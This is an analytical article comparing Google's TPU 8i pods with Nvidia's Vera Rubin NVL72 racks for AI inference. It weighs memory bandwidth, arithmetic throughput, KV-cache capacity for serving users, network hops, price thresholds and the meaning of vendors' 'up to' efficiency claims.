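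Arithmetic speed alone is a poor way to rank chips for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, also compares them on memory and communication between chips. The table multiplies each chip's specifications by the number of chips in its system, leaving out the 128 TPUs in a pod that are probably spares.

| | One TPU 8i | One Rubin | 1,024 TPU 8i | 72 Rubin |
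|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 10.1 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 10.3 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 295 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 8,800 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |

About 184 TPU 8i chips equal the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin chips, and about 356 equal its arithmetic throughput. Google therefore needs a large network partly to make up for slower chips. To read its weights as fast as it could on the Rubin rack, where all the chips are one switch apart, a model would need 184 TPUs across six Boardfly groups, with routes of up to seven hops.

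Beyond that point, the larger system can produce each token faster if its hops are quick enough. With DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight and every expert in use, Nvidia's rack needs 0.42 milliseconds to read the weights, and 1,024 TPUs need 0.08. If a trip through Nvidia's switch takes one microsecond, two trips in each of 58 layers bring the rack's total to 0.54 milliseconds. The TPUs beat that only if a Boardfly hop takes less than about 0.57 microseconds. SemiAnalysis found that small messages often cross a torus sooner than an Nvidia switch, which suggests that hops are quick enough, but that finding predates any test of Boardfly.

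The comparison of speed for one user sets 1,024 TPUs against a single rack, so a fuller comparison also considers how many users similar numbers of chips can serve. Fourteen racks hold 1,008 Rubins, and an operator could run a separate copy of the model in each rack. The number of users then depends on how much KV cache the chips can read in each pass after reading the weights. In 10 milliseconds, a rack can read 15.8 TB. If the model has 10 trillion weights at one byte each, the weights take up 10 TB of that, which leaves 5.8 TB for caches, or 82 TB across 14 racks. A TPU pod can read 88 TB in the same time and holds only one copy of the weights, so it has 78 TB left for caches.

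| Model and time per pass | Cache read by 14 Rubin racks | Cache read by 1,024 TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| 671 billion weights, 10 ms | 212 TB | 87 TB |
| 10 trillion weights, 10 ms | 82 TB | 78 TB |
| 10 trillion weights, 7 ms | 15 TB | 52 TB |

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the weights are a small part of what each rack reads, and Rubin's faster memory lets it serve more than twice as many users as the pod. For the model with 10 trillion weights, the two systems serve nearly the same number of users at 10 milliseconds. At 7 milliseconds, the racks spend almost all their time rereading weights, and the pod serves more than three times as many users. Below about 6.3 milliseconds, a rack cannot finish reading the weights in time.

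A larger domain therefore helps more than faster chips when the model is very large and answers must come quickly. Storing the weights in FP4 shifts the advantage back towards Nvidia. At 10 milliseconds, the 10-trillion-weight model would then leave 152 TB for caches on the Nvidia racks and 83 TB on the pod. These figures leave out communication, which would slow the pod more because its routes are longer, and they assume the pod's software can divide one model evenly over 1,024 chips.

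Prices could change the result again. Chip for chip, the 8i provides memory bandwidth more cheaply than Rubin only if its price is less than 39% of Rubin's, and arithmetic more cheaply only if its price is less than 20%. SemiAnalysis estimates that an outside buyer pays a little over half as much for an Ironwood as for a B300. But the 8i provides memory capacity more cheaply at any price below Rubin's, which helps operators who need to keep many long conversations in memory without rereading all of them in every pass.

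Rubin has the advantage in prefill, because arithmetic capacity usually limits prefill speed and each Rubin has about five times as much as a TPU 8i. It also has the advantage when traffic is concentrated between a few chips, because every processor in the Nvidia rack connects to the shared switches, while traffic between two Boardfly groups depends on one cable. An operator can therefore place parts of a model anywhere in the Nvidia rack without planning around the network.

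Nvidia's customers can also connect more than one rack. Tom's Hardware puts the limit for Nvidia's current generation at 576 accelerators, which is eight such racks, or half the size of a Boardfly pod. Google planned to rent out Vera Rubin racks alongside its TPUs, and Vahdat and Lohmeyer say that its Virgo network can join up to 80,000 of Nvidia's processors in one data centre. However, a mixture-of-experts model spread over several of these racks would have to send tokens over Virgo at every layer. Ibarra and colleagues argue that even Ironwood pods can spread experts more widely than an NVL72 can.

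### Forecasts of parity with Rubin

Ibarra and colleagues "strongly believe" that the TPU 8i with Boardfly will be competitive with the Rubin rack. They base this forecast on the 8i's native FP4 support rather than its network. Their forecast that Ironwood would catch up with the GB300 seems to have held up well, though SemiAnalysis also made that assessment.

XPU.pub expects the new TPUs to cost Google less to deploy and run than Rubin would, but wrote in April that there was too little detail on their raw throughput to settle the comparison. Google has an easier task than Nvidia because its chips need to perform well on only a few of its own production models. Nvidia has to support many customers' models, so each company could be right to prefer its own chip.

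Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's own measurements on recorded coding tasks by agents, in which Vera Rubin NVL72 delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. This ratio is not comparable with the doubling per watt that Google claims over Ironwood, because an "up to" figure may come from whichever speed gives the largest ratio. Suppose an old system can serve 1,000 users per megawatt at 50 tokens per second but only 10 at 150 tokens per second, which is close to its limit. If a new system can serve 2,000 and 300 users at those speeds, the improvement is twofold at the lower speed and thirtyfold at the higher one. The same caution applies to Google's "up to" figure of 80% at low-latency targets.

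The 8i Max narrows the gap with Nvidia's Rubin per package. Its two chips together reach about 40% of Rubin's arithmetic throughput and 78% of its memory bandwidth, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware, though they still use the older HBM3E memory. SemiAnalysis plans to add the TPU 8i to InferenceX and to its agent benchmark, AgentX, and to compare it with Nvidia's processors, with both using FP4.
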